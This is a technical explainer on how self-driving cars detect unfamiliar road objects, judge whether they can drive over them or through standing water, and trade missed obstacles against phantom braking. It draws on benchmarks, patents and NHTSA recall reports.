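### Scoring unfamiliar pixels

Cameras can look for unfamiliar objects too. Anomaly segmentation marks the image pixels that belong to no trained category, without naming the object. The simplest methods take an ordinary segmentation network and measure how doubtful its output is at each pixel:

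Maximum softmax score = 1 − largest p

Entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

In each case, a higher value means a stranger pixel. The table shows the results of applying these formulas to the three sets of raw scores used earlier. It also includes a fourth method, which reverses the sign of the highest raw score.

| Anomaly score | Raw scores 9.0, 1.0, 0.1 | Raw scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | Raw scores −8.0, −9.0, −9.9 |
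|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Entropy | 0.004 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Highest raw score, reversed | −9.0 | −2.0 | 8.0 |
| Energy | −9.0 | −2.4 | 7.6 |

Maximum softmax and entropy use the percentages, so they cannot distinguish the last two columns. Energy and the highest raw score use the raw scores, so they show that the last pixel fits no category. None of the four measures detects the mistake in the first column if the object is a ramp that the network has confidently classified as a car.

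Newer segmentation networks divide the image differently. They propose around 100 regions, called masks, each with its own category probabilities and a probability for every pixel that it belongs to the mask. A pixel then counts as strange if no confident mask claims it. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, describe how an earlier method called Maskomaly does this. Every pixel starts with a score of 1, and each mask whose category confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.7, can lower it:

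New score = the smaller of the old score and (1 − mask probability × category confidence)

If a road mask has a category confidence of 0.98, the anomaly score of an asphalt pixel with a 0.95 probability of belonging to that mask drops to 0.07. The score of a pixel on the ramp with a 0.20 probability drops only to 0.80, and stays there if no other mask includes the pixel.

Yan and Elger add a check for gaps in the road mask, the area of the image that the software has labeled as road. The software traces the mask's outline, fills it in, and treats any gap inside as a possible obstacle. It then uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a written description, to compare each gap with descriptions of 19 known categories. If a category matches with a confidence above 0.8, the software dismisses the gap as something known, such as a car. Otherwise it gives the gap an anomaly score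 of 0.99. A bright lamp reflection on wet asphalt might also leave a gap and match none of the 19 categories, and would then get the same score as a real obstacle.

### What the metrics count

Researchers mostly compare anomaly scores by average precision (AP), which they also use for car detection. AP summarizes performance over all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect method scores 100%.

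The false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the anomalous pixels. Even when this rate is small, most of the flagged pixels can be wrong. For example, if a two-megapixel image contains one obstacle of 1,000 pixels, a method with an FPR95 of 1% finds 950 of them but also flags about 20,000 normal pixels. Only about 4.5% of the flagged pixels are then correct.

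Both measures also count pixels rather than objects, so if a nearby sofa covers 9,500 pixels and a distant brick covers 500, a method can reach 95% recall while missing the brick completely.

Yan and Elger's table lists results for many methods on 100 images from Lost and Found, a collection of real road scenes with small hazards. The images are part of a benchmark called Fishyscapes. The label "Outliers" marks methods that the developers also trained on artificial examples of strange objects.

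| Type of score | Method | Outliers | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | MSP | No | 6.0 | 45.6 |
| Highest raw score | MaxLogit | No | 18.8 | 38.1 |
| Entropy | Meta-OoD | Yes | 41.3 | 37.7 |
| Energy | PEBAL | Yes | 58.8 | 4.8 |
| Masks | RbA | No | 61.0 | 10.6 |
| Masks | RbA | Yes | 70.8 | 6.3 |
| Masks and road gaps | Yan and Elger | No | 67.4 | 11.2 |

Adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" to the CLIP check raised Yan and Elger's AP to 75.0%. The plain softmax score is a poor guide, but the methods also differ in network and training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the score itself. The ranking also changes with the test. On another set of small road obstacles, the energy method scored an AP of 10.5% and the entropy method 94.1%.

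### Training on invented objects

Developers can't collect photographs of every object that might fall onto a road, so they make artificial examples, usually by pasting unrelated objects into road scenes. Ilyas and colleagues used this idea to add a category for unfamiliar objects to an ordinary object detector.

Researchers asked ChatGPT to list objects that would be unusual in a street, then used an image generator to paint them into 10,702 road photographs. The list had 90 kinds of object, including chairs, lamps and printers. A second model checked each result because the generator sometimes painted another car when told to replace a car with something odd. The check caught 1,307 of these errors, which would otherwise have trained the detector to treat some cars as unknown objects.

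The team then tested the detector and an ordinary one, trained on the same scenes without the invented objects, on real photographs. The ordinary detector got credit for any box it drew around a strange object, even if the label was wrong.

| Test set | Ordinary detector: recall | Ordinary detector: false alarms | With invented objects: recall | With invented objects: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
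| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 144 | 85.2% | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 6,772 | 57.3% | 1,222 |
| Lost and Found | 28.7% | 3,932 | 64.6% | 2,565 |

On the Lost and Found dataset, the new training more than doubled recall and cut false alarms by a third. The detector still missed about a third of the strange objects, and two-thirds of its detections were false.

The test objects did not need to be on the training list. When the team removed the 20 kinds that also appeared in the test sets, one detector's average precision fell by at most 1.5 points. A second detector's fell by up to about 4 points, but it fell just as much when the team removed 20 unrelated kinds instead, so the variety of training objects seems to matter more than whether they match the test objects.

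The extra category also made the detector slightly worse at detecting familiar objects. Its average precision fell by 1.2 points for cars and by 3.5 points for bicycles, from 35.8% to 32.3%. Bicycles were already scarce in the training photographs, and the image generator had painted over some of them. A developer would have to weigh these losses against the better detection of debris.

### Current benchmark results

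Two other test collections appear in most recent work. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one set of 100 images with varied strange objects and another of 327 with small obstacles on the road. Its organisers keep the correct answers private so that developers can't tune their methods to them. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares its own method with earlier ones on both sets and on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. Each cell gives AP followed by FPR95, in per cent.

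| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan: anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan: obstacles | Fishyscapes: Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

No method leads on all three. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost and Found but flags over half of the normal pixels on the varied anomalies. LARAD has the best AP on the varied anomalies, though its lead over UNO is tiny for a set of 100 images. On Lost and Found, LARAD's rate of 11.6% would mean about 243,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a full image. The obstacles in that set are very small and isolated, like a strip of tyre on an empty motorway. Mu and colleagues attribute the result to LARAD's reliance on the surrounding layout, which makes it less sensitive to such obstacles.

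AnoVox, a large collection of simulated driving data, tests whether software can also locate a strange object. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) used 1,850 of its frames to test eight methods developed mainly for factory inspection, which learn what normal images look like and flag departures. One of them, PatchCore, stores small patches of normal images and measures how far each new patch is from its nearest match. It separated frames with a strange object from normal ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 out of 1. But its pixel-level average precision was at most 0.09, which means it was poor at locating the object within the frame.

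The best method in the comparison reached a pixel-level average precision of 0.68. Dinomaly came close behind, but it tended to miss very small or distant objects and sometimes marked the wrong area on bends. A warning that something is odd may be enough to alert a driver, but a car needs an object's position to steer around it. The frames came from only ten simulated scenes, so the near-perfect results for whole images may not carry over to unfamiliar roads.

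Lidar anomaly detection is less advanced. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested a system that combines lidar with eight cameras on recordings of real, unexpected road objects. The software sorts lidar points into a grid of 25 cm cells and, for each occupied cell, uses the parts of the camera images that seem relevant. The images can change each point's lidar features by at most 10%, which limits the damage from a bad camera view. Without that limit, average precision fell from 35.7% to 18.4%.

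ReinSeg's false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) was 10.6%, down from 34.9% for an earlier lidar-only method. Over 1,960 scans, ReinSeg still wrongly flagged 20.55 million points, nearly all on the road surface. An average scan had about 10,500 false positives and 45 points from real anomalies. A car that braked for every flagged point would barely move, so any practical system has to accept more misses or filter the points with further checks.

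### Ordinary objects in odd places

Mu and colleagues argue that most methods wrongly treat unusual texture as the sign of an anomaly. Networks learn this from training images in which the anomalies are pasted in from other photographs, so their textures stand out. The networks may then overlook a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the middle of the lane, since both are ordinary roadside objects.

To correct this, the team took background objects from ordinary street photographs and moved them onto the road in the same kind of scene. People then removed implausible images, such as those with floating objects, which left just over 6,000. The moved objects match the rest of the scene in lighting and texture, so their position is the main clue that something is wrong.

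Adding these images to the training data raised average precision on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs, from 92.1% to 94.1%. This supports the argument only weakly, because RoadAnomaly contains animals, rocks and debris, and the team did not build a separate test of ordinary objects in the wrong place. Adding 6,000 images of some other kind might also have helped as much.

LARAD's design may also work against its purpose. Its extra anomaly-detection stage concentrates on parts of the image where the underlying network's maximum softmax score is above 0.1. If the network classifies a misplaced bin as something familiar with more than 90% confidence, that stage largely skips it. Letting the stage use the whole image lowered AP slightly, to 93.3%, presumably because it picked up more of the background. LARAD still raises false alarms, and in two examples it flagged a carriage and some distant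 mountains.

A detector can also react to a familiar object that isn't there. Researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road, and a Tesla Model X slowed from 18 to 14 mph. This is probably because the detector was trained on real objects and not on projections labelled as fakes, so the right outline and colours were enough to trigger it. Anomaly scores are little help here because the projected figure resembles pedestrians in the training data. A distance measurement should show that the picture is flat, but this car had radar and still braked.

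### Rain, darkness and partly hidden objects

There is little evidence on how well anomaly segmentation works on wet roads. The obstacle set in SegmentMeIfYouCan includes night-time and bad-weather images, but Yan and Elger, like Mu and colleagues, report a single score for the whole set, so a good score could include poor results on the wet scenes. Zhang and colleagues tested ReinSeg with missing and overexposed camera images, but not with rain. Lamp reflections would probably cause false alarms in methods that look for odd textures, and the road points that lidar loses on wet asphalt could affect ReinSeg's grid.

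Tests with familiar objects give some idea of how weather affects detection. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They averaged the confidence of five detectors, all of which had a category for stop signs, and required an average of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road.

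The detectors met that standard in many of the roughly 2,000 simulated scenes. Fog and a low sun or darkness had the largest effects of the weather and lighting conditions. The paper examines some of the worst cases in detail:

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it passed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | Almost 0 | About 13.5 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
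| Rainy night, same ambulance | Almost 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Low sun, heaviest rain, fog, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 19.5 m, but steadily only at about 8 m |

The parked ambulance caused most of the delay in the first three cases. Rain added only another metre or two. The rain had a more worrying effect at night, when average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres and then dropped to 0.55 three metres later. A planner that had started to brake for the sign might then release the brakes.

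The five detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, not driving data, and used single camera images without a map or lidar. A real car would probably do better, and it might also start braking before confidence reached 0.75.

In another respect, the test was too generous. Vassilev and colleagues calculate stopping distance in metres from the speed *s* in km/h, the reaction time *r* in seconds and the friction *f* between tyre and road:

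Stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75. The distance rises to 32 metres at 0.5 and to 51 metres at 0.25, the paper's example of a wet road. But the researchers used the dry-road distance for every simulated scene, including those with rain. A detector could therefore pass in the rain by recognising the sign at 26 metres, too late for the car to stop.

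## How a car decides whether it can drive over something

A paper bag and a concrete block can have the same outline in a camera image and fill the same cells of an occupancy grid, but the car can drive over only the bag. After the car detects an object, the main question is therefore still its drivability, meaning whether a vehicle can pass over or through it without harm.

The bag and the block differ in weight and stiffness, but no sensor on the car measures either. The software has to infer them from evidence such as surface texture, the strength of the laser reflection, or whether the object stirs in the wind. The car may break its suspension or crash if the software wrongly treats a block as harmless, and it may brake hard in front of a lorry if the software mistakes a bag for a hazard.

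### Waymo's drivability classifier

In 2016, Waymo applied for a patent on software that determines whether a car can drive over an object. Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that self-driving cars often stopped abruptly or swerved for things they could have driven over, which risked a crash with other traffic.

The software starts with every object the perception system has detected and removes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which the car should never drive over. It then removes anything already on the stored map or too far from the car's planned path. Objects that are about as tall as the bumper or have a jagged shape need no further analysis because the car should avoid them. These steps may leave only one low object in the lane to analyze.

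Removing pedestrians first works only if the software recognises them. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly labelled a woman pushing a bicycle as "other". In a system like Waymo's, an unrecognised person would stay on the list of possible debris. A standing adult would be too tall to pass the height check, but whether the car drove over someone lying in the road might depend on the drivability classifier alone.

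The classifier takes in the object's size, shape, density, reflectivity and texture, among other properties, and sometimes its type. It then gives a confidence value for each of up to four classes, and the software compares each value with a threshold. Ferguson and colleagues offer these examples:

| Class | Typical object | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable | Paper, leaves | 0.9 | Drive over it, slowing more for larger objects |
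| Drivable if straddled | Low piece of scrap metal | 0.8 | Steer so that it passes between the wheels |
| Not drivable | Brick, concrete | 0.25 | Stop or go round |
| Not drivable, but likely to move | Squirrel, bird | 0.9 | Slow down, then stop or go round if it stays |

The thresholds are set cautiously, so the software needs 90% confidence to drive over something but only 25% to treat it as an obstacle. In one example, the classifier is 95% confident that a squirrel is not drivable and 80% confident that it will move away. Because 80% is below the 90% threshold, the car treats the squirrel as an obstacle, as it would a brick.

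The example thresholds also leave a gap, since an object that is 85% likely to be drivable and 15% likely not to be meets neither. Ferguson and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids this, in which the car's speed varies continuously with the confidence value. The calculation can also include the object's size, the speed limit, and the distance and speed of the vehicle behind.

The same classification can help predict what other drivers will do. A driver in the next lane may swerve into the self-driving car's lane to avoid a brick, but will probably drive straight over a paper bag.

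The application doesn't show that Waymo ever put this classifier in its cars, but a later recall shows that the cars used some kind of "damage score."

### Learning from what other drivers did

Training the classifier requires many objects labeled as drivable or not drivable. Ferguson and colleagues propose taking these labels from the behavior of traffic. If any vehicle drives over an object, the software labels it drivable, and if a vehicle slows down or moves round it, the software labels it not drivable. This saves the expense of having people inspect the debris.

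But the labels record what drivers did, which may not have been safe. They can mark an empty bag as dangerous because a driver swerved around it, or a piece of metal as harmless because a driver never noticed it.

The Model Y that hit the metal ramp in 2025 would have produced a wrong label of this kind, because a car behind it would have seen only a vehicle drive over a ramp and keep going. According to Dnistran, though, the two men found a sheared suspension bracket when they put the car on a lift, and it would not charge at the next charging stop. The repair estimate exceeded $22,000, but about $17,000 of that was for a battery that already had a fault before the crash.

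Drivability also depends on the vehicle. The editor of Electrek says he was following a truck in a rented Tesla on Autopilot in 2020 when the truck drove over a blown-out tyre. He had less than two seconds to react, with a ditch on one side and a car on the other. He braked but still hit the tyre, and Tesla estimated the repair at roughly $10,000. A car using the patent's rule would have classed the tyre as drivable because the truck had driven over it. Developers could limit the problem by having cars copy only vehicles of similar size, or by checking their own cars for damage afterwards.

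### When braking is worth the risk

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the object is harmful. Braking for a harmless object costs C_brake, which includes the risk of a crash from behind. Driving into a harmful one costs C_hit. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

Cost of braking = (1 − p) × C_brake

Cost of driving on = p × C_hit

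Braking is the better choice when p × C_hit is larger than (1 − p) × C_brake, which rearranges to:

p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit)

If a needless stop costs 5 and a harmful impact costs 100, the threshold is 5/105, or 4.8%. The car should brake even if it is about 95% likely that the object is harmless. Other invented costs show how traffic and speed change the result:

| Situation | C_brake | C_hit | Brake if *p* exceeds |
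|---|---|---|---|
| Some traffic behind | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Nobody behind | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Lorry close behind | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Twice the speed, nobody behind | 1 | 400 | 0.2% |
| Twice the speed, lorry close behind | 160 | 400 | 29% |

Doubling the speed quadruples a car's kinetic energy, so the harm from an impact is four times as large in the table. With nobody behind, this makes braking worthwhile at a much lower probability *p*. With a lorry close behind, a rear-end crash also becomes worse, and if both harms increase by the same factor, the threshold for braking stays the same. Higher speed also makes *p* harder to estimate, because the car needs a longer distance to stop and has to decide while the object is still small in the image.

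Under the patent's rule, the car drives over an object only if its confidence that this is safe exceeds 90%, so it avoids the object once the probability of harm reaches 10%. That threshold is right if an impact is nine times as bad as a needless stop. If a needless stop is weighted 5 and an impact 100, the threshold should be about 95%.

All this assumes that *p* is accurate. A 4.8% threshold is of little use if objects that the software rates at 2% are actually harmful 10% of the time, and the percentages from a closed-set classifier can be much further off than that.

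The car can also slow gently. Suppose the penalty for this is 1 if the object is harmless and 30 if it is harmful, because the car still hits it but at a lower speed. With the original penalties of 5 and 100, driving on is best when the probability that the object is harmful is below 1.4%, slowing is best between 1.4% and 12%, and hard braking is best above that. Slowing also gives the sensors more time to identify the object. However, slowing isn't always enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

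*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) uses simulation to measure the trade-off between misses and false alarms in a backup brake, which is meant for sudden intrusions that a car's main system cannot process in time. When something crossed the car's path, the backup braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%). It also braked in 799 of 71,497 trials that needed no braking (1.1%). To keep false alarms low, the software waits until several consecutive scans give the same result, which probably explains many of the misses.

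A false alarm rate of 1.1% could still be far too high on the road, where most crossings are harmless. If one crossing in 10,000 were a real emergency, the backup would brake needlessly about 150 times for every collision it caught. The simulated trials probably included more close calls than normal traffic does, so the ratio on real roads should be better.

### Poles, gates and debris that Waymo's cars hit

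On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo recalled 672 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo submitted, the company lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
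- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, as it might be when the car pulled over.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The software had detected the pole and given it a low score. Waymo does not explain in the filing how the score works or why it was low. If the score is *p* in the formula above, a pole scored at 1% would fall below the 4.8% threshold, and the car would drive on even if it had located the pole precisely.

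The fault may have stayed hidden because, on most streets, a kerb on the map or a parked car beside the pole would have kept the Waymo away. The recall covers software and maps going back to March 2022, so the low scores may have gone unnoticed for as long as two years. Waymo changed the software and added hard road edges to the map near poles.

A second recall, in 2025, covered 1,212 Waymo cars that might hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had raised seven of them with Waymo, and Waymo then disclosed nine more. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them, but doesn't say how many had each cause. A chain across an entrance is hard to detect because it is thin enough to return few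 lidar points. Once detected, it might look like something light that the car could push through.

Waymo finished updating its software more than four months before it decided on the recall. It says the new version significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but the filing doesn't include collision rates from before or after the update.

Companies also report individual debris strikes to NHTSA. In San Francisco in February 2023, a Waymo car crossing an intersection at 12 mph hit some cardboard and was damaged (NHTSA's *Report 30270-5081* (2023)). A drivability classifier might reasonably treat cardboard as harmless, although a box can have something heavy inside.

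In December 2024, another Waymo in the city braked for a vacuum cleaner lying on its side across a lane line but still struck it with a front tyre at 24 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9566* (2025). NHTSA's *Report 30270-9517* (2024) describes a collision the same month in Culver City, where a Waymo travelling at 15 mph hit a piece of debris that lodged in its wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on. A car therefore needs to assess whether an object could get stuck underneath, as well as whether it can clear it.

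All of these strikes happened in clear weather, and nobody reported an injury. The reports don't include how the software classified the object, so they can't show whether it missed the debris or judged it safe to drive over. They also can't give an error rate, because driving harmlessly over a bag doesn't produce a crash report.

### Debris and Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also had trouble with debris other than the ramp in 2025. Jalopnik reports that when the car-review site Edmunds tested a 2026 Model Y with the latest software, the car would not avoid debris in the road and the tester had to steer round it.

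Tesla released version 14 of the software that October. Its release notes, which Electrek (2025) reproduced, list improved "offsetting" for debris such as tyres, tree branches and boxes. Offsetting presumably means moving sideways to pass the object.

In August 2026, two owners posted videos of cars failing to respond to much larger objects. One car did not slow down as it approached a fallen tree at night, so the driver stopped it himself. Williams reports in *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees* that the driver tried the same spot three more times with the same result. The other car drove over a log at 32 mph on a wet, foggy rural road without braking or swerving, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*.

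Both owners said they were running version 14.1 Lite, a compressed version for Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer. Cars with that computer have 1.2-megapixel cameras, while newer cars have 5-megapixel ones. If the cameras cover the same field of view, an object occupies about a quarter as many pixels in the older car's image. The videos are therefore weak evidence about newer Teslas.

They also don't show where the software went wrong. A small log might be hard to classify as drivable or not, but any reasonable classifier would label a tree lying across the road as undrivable. The tree failure looks more like a failure to detect the tree, or a gap in the training data, and the repeated result suggests that it was not a one-off error.

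Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) reports that an owner traveled more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without intervening. This shows that such a trip is possible, but one trip is weak evidence about rare hazards. Even if the trip were a random sample of driving, a car that needed an intervention every 900 miles on average would still complete 2,700 miles without one about 5% of the time. The account doesn't mention whether the car met any debris.

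### Braking for nothing

In the opposite failure, which drivers call phantom braking, a car slows suddenly for no visible reason. NHTSA investigated it in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. By the time the agency closed the case in June 2026, it had received 1,182 complaints directly and had more than 25,000 from Tesla's records.

In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) notes that many of these events happened in sunshine, on shadowed roads. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², roughly half the limit Uber had set for its test cars. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and NHTSA found no collisions.

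Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's removal of radar in mid-2021, which left the cars with only cameras to tell a shadow from a dark object. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints also rose and fell with publicity, so these numbers may exaggerate the improvement. NHTSA closed the case because the hazard appeared low, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

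Reducing phantom braking may lead to more debris strikes, because a higher braking threshold prevents some false alarms but makes the car miss more real obstacles. NHTSA's summary doesn't cover whether Tesla's updates had this effect. Better sensors or training could reduce both kinds of error at once.

Needless braking does cause crashes in other cars. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled vehicles whose automatic emergency braking could engage earlier than the driver expected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, Hyundai describes the camera software as "conservatively tuned" and acknowledges that sudden braking may lead to a rear-end crash. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) lists more than 421,000 vehicles and 376 reports. In four of those reports, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly causing four injuries.

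Heavy trucks have the same problem. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a November 2026 recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. A software fault set the radar's position further left than it really was, so the software misjudged where real objects were and could brake for a stationary one in the next lane. An earlier NHTSA investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks began with hundreds of reports of false braking, including 24 involving a crash and one involving a death.

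Waiting briefly before braking would prevent some false alarms. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulations in which phantom obstacles were inserted into the data a car received. The car braked hard in 41.8% of motorway runs, and in nearly three-quarters of those, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. A car that waited 0.3 seconds would have ignored most of these phantoms, but at 75 mph it would also travel another 10 metres towards a real obstacle. No run ended in a collision, though the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of affected runs.

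Engineers also struggle to count false alarms in real traffic. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) explains that test engineers often rely on human judgement to decide whether a car braked correctly. Once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not. The problem has become more pressing since July 2024, when the European Union made automatic emergency braking compulsory on newly registered cars.

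Stopping completely on a motorway can be far worse than slowing briefly. At about 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025, a pickup hit a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a motorway lane in Mesa, Arizona, killing the Tesla's driver. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The reason the car had stopped is unknown and may not have been phantom braking, but the crash shows how large C_brake can be when a car stops in fast traffic.

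### Ordinary objects beside the road

An object outside a car's lane can still make the car stop. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrashFuzz, a program that rearranges bins, benches, trees and other street furniture in a simulator until a self-driving system breaks a traffic law. Every arrangement had to follow real placement rules, mostly from Singapore, so the bins could not block the road. The team tested version 7 of Baidu's Apollo software and found arrangements that made it break 15 of 24 traffic laws.

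In most cases, Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed. It sometimes labelled a bin as a pedestrian and waited for it to move. It could also classify two neighbouring bins as one vehicle. A few cases were more dangerous, including one in which Apollo detected a red traffic light as green.

The researchers divided the 24 laws into 82 specific ways of breaking them and counted how many Apollo committed. Even with no objects added to the roadside, it committed an average of 7, compared with about 13 with one object and 20 with seven. The search program was designed to find arrangements that made Apollo break the laws, so these figures don't show how often a normal street would confuse the software.

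In separate checks, Apollo also sometimes ignored objects that matter: a shopping trolley, a warning stand and bags of rubbish. It therefore risked both stopping for a harmless bin on the pavement and hitting a trolley in the lane. The perception software in Autoware, another open-source driving system, made similar labelling errors in the team's tests.

Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies, by Wan et al. and Wang et al., in which cones, lights and other objects made driving software behave too cautiously or incorrectly. The TrashFuzz results all come from running older versions of open-source software in simulation, so they may not apply to current robotaxis. But they show that a wrong label can make the software stop for a harmless object, even when it has measured the object's position correctly.

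### The risk of going round

Steering round an object avoids hitting it or stopping suddenly, but the space beside it may be more dangerous than the object. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes closed for construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

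Waymo restricted its motorway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. It did not identify the hazards the cars were avoiding, so it is unclear whether any were debris. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may have entered one.

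## Standing water: seeing it and judging its depth

A self-driving car has to judge whether it can drive through a flooded lane without harm, just as it must judge whether it can drive over a ramp or a paper bag. With water, the answer depends mostly on depth, which the surface hides. A thin film, a puddle and a flooded underpass can all look like the same smooth, bright patch of road, because the camera mostly records reflected sky.

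### How software detects water

Reflections that hide lane lines can also help a car detect water. *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* (Nguyen, Milford and Mahony, 2017) reviews earlier work by Rankin and Matthies, who looked for patches of ground that match the colour of the sky or change colour as the camera approaches. The colour changes because light from the mud below gradually replaces the reflected sky. These methods work well in wide open spaces, with a clearly defined pool more than 7 metres away. On a city street, the water may reflect buildings and trees instead of the sky.

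Polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, offers another cue. Water reflects horizontal vibrations more strongly than vertical ones. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the Fresnel equations give these shares:

| Point on the road | Horizontal light reflected | Vertical light reflected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m ahead | 30% | 10% |
| 16 m ahead | 67% | 49% |
| 40 m ahead | 85% | 75% |

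A camera with two lenses, one behind a horizontal filter and one behind a vertical filter, should record water as brighter in one image than in the other. The brightness ratio falls from 3 to 1 at 5 metres to about 1.1 to 1 at 40 metres, so distant water is harder to detect this way.

Nguyen and colleagues built such a camera and drove it along a wet country road. Light from the sky is already polarised, which can weaken or reverse the difference between the two images, so they also gave the software the direction of each pixel relative to the car. On 65 test images, adding these directions raised precision from 25% to 38% and lowered recall from 91% to 86%. Most of the pixels that the software marked as water were still wrong by the researchers' labels, but many of these were wet ground that the labels did not count as puddles, so the software was detecting water without distinguishing a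 thin film from a puddle.

The camera detected about 90% of the water between 3 and 10 metres away, but as little as 20% at about 35 metres. The stopping-distance formula used for the stop-sign tests gives about 51 metres for a car travelling at 40 mph, assuming a one-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.5.

Lidar can also help detect water, which leaves a hole in the point cloud. *FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) contains about 5,340 sets of camera and lidar data from five sites around Brisbane, mostly recorded after a major flood. The lidar often returned no reliable points across most of the water. Such a hole is useful evidence of water, but a thin film on smooth asphalt can also produce one.

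The same team tested networks that label water in camera images. The scores below are overlap ratios (shared area divided by total area), like those used for lane lines, averaged over each site's images.

| Network | Mount Cotton | Cambogan | Dairy Creek | Holmview | Pullenvale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab V3 with a reflection layer | 86.9% | 31.1% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 18.0% |
| V-Flood | 30.3% | 19.4% | 43.4% | 19.8% | 19.5% |
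| YOLOv8 | 19.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 24.9% |

The one high score comes from Mount Cotton, where the researchers trained that network. Mount Cotton has puddles, while three of the other sites have serious floods, and what the network learned from the puddles evidently did not carry over to the floods. The scoring is also generous in counting an image with no water as 100% if the network marks none.

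Distance was again a problem at Cambogan, where DeepLab missed most of the flooding at a moderate distance but marked it fairly well close up. The networks also wrongly marked shadows and uneven road surfaces as water. Malone and colleagues warn that these false alarms could cause phantom braking.

### Inferring the depth

None of these methods measures the water's depth. To estimate depth from an image, software needs an object of known size in the water. If a 12 cm kerb is still visible, the water beside it is less than 12 cm deep. If the water reaches the centre of a car wheel 66 cm across, it is about 33 cm deep there.

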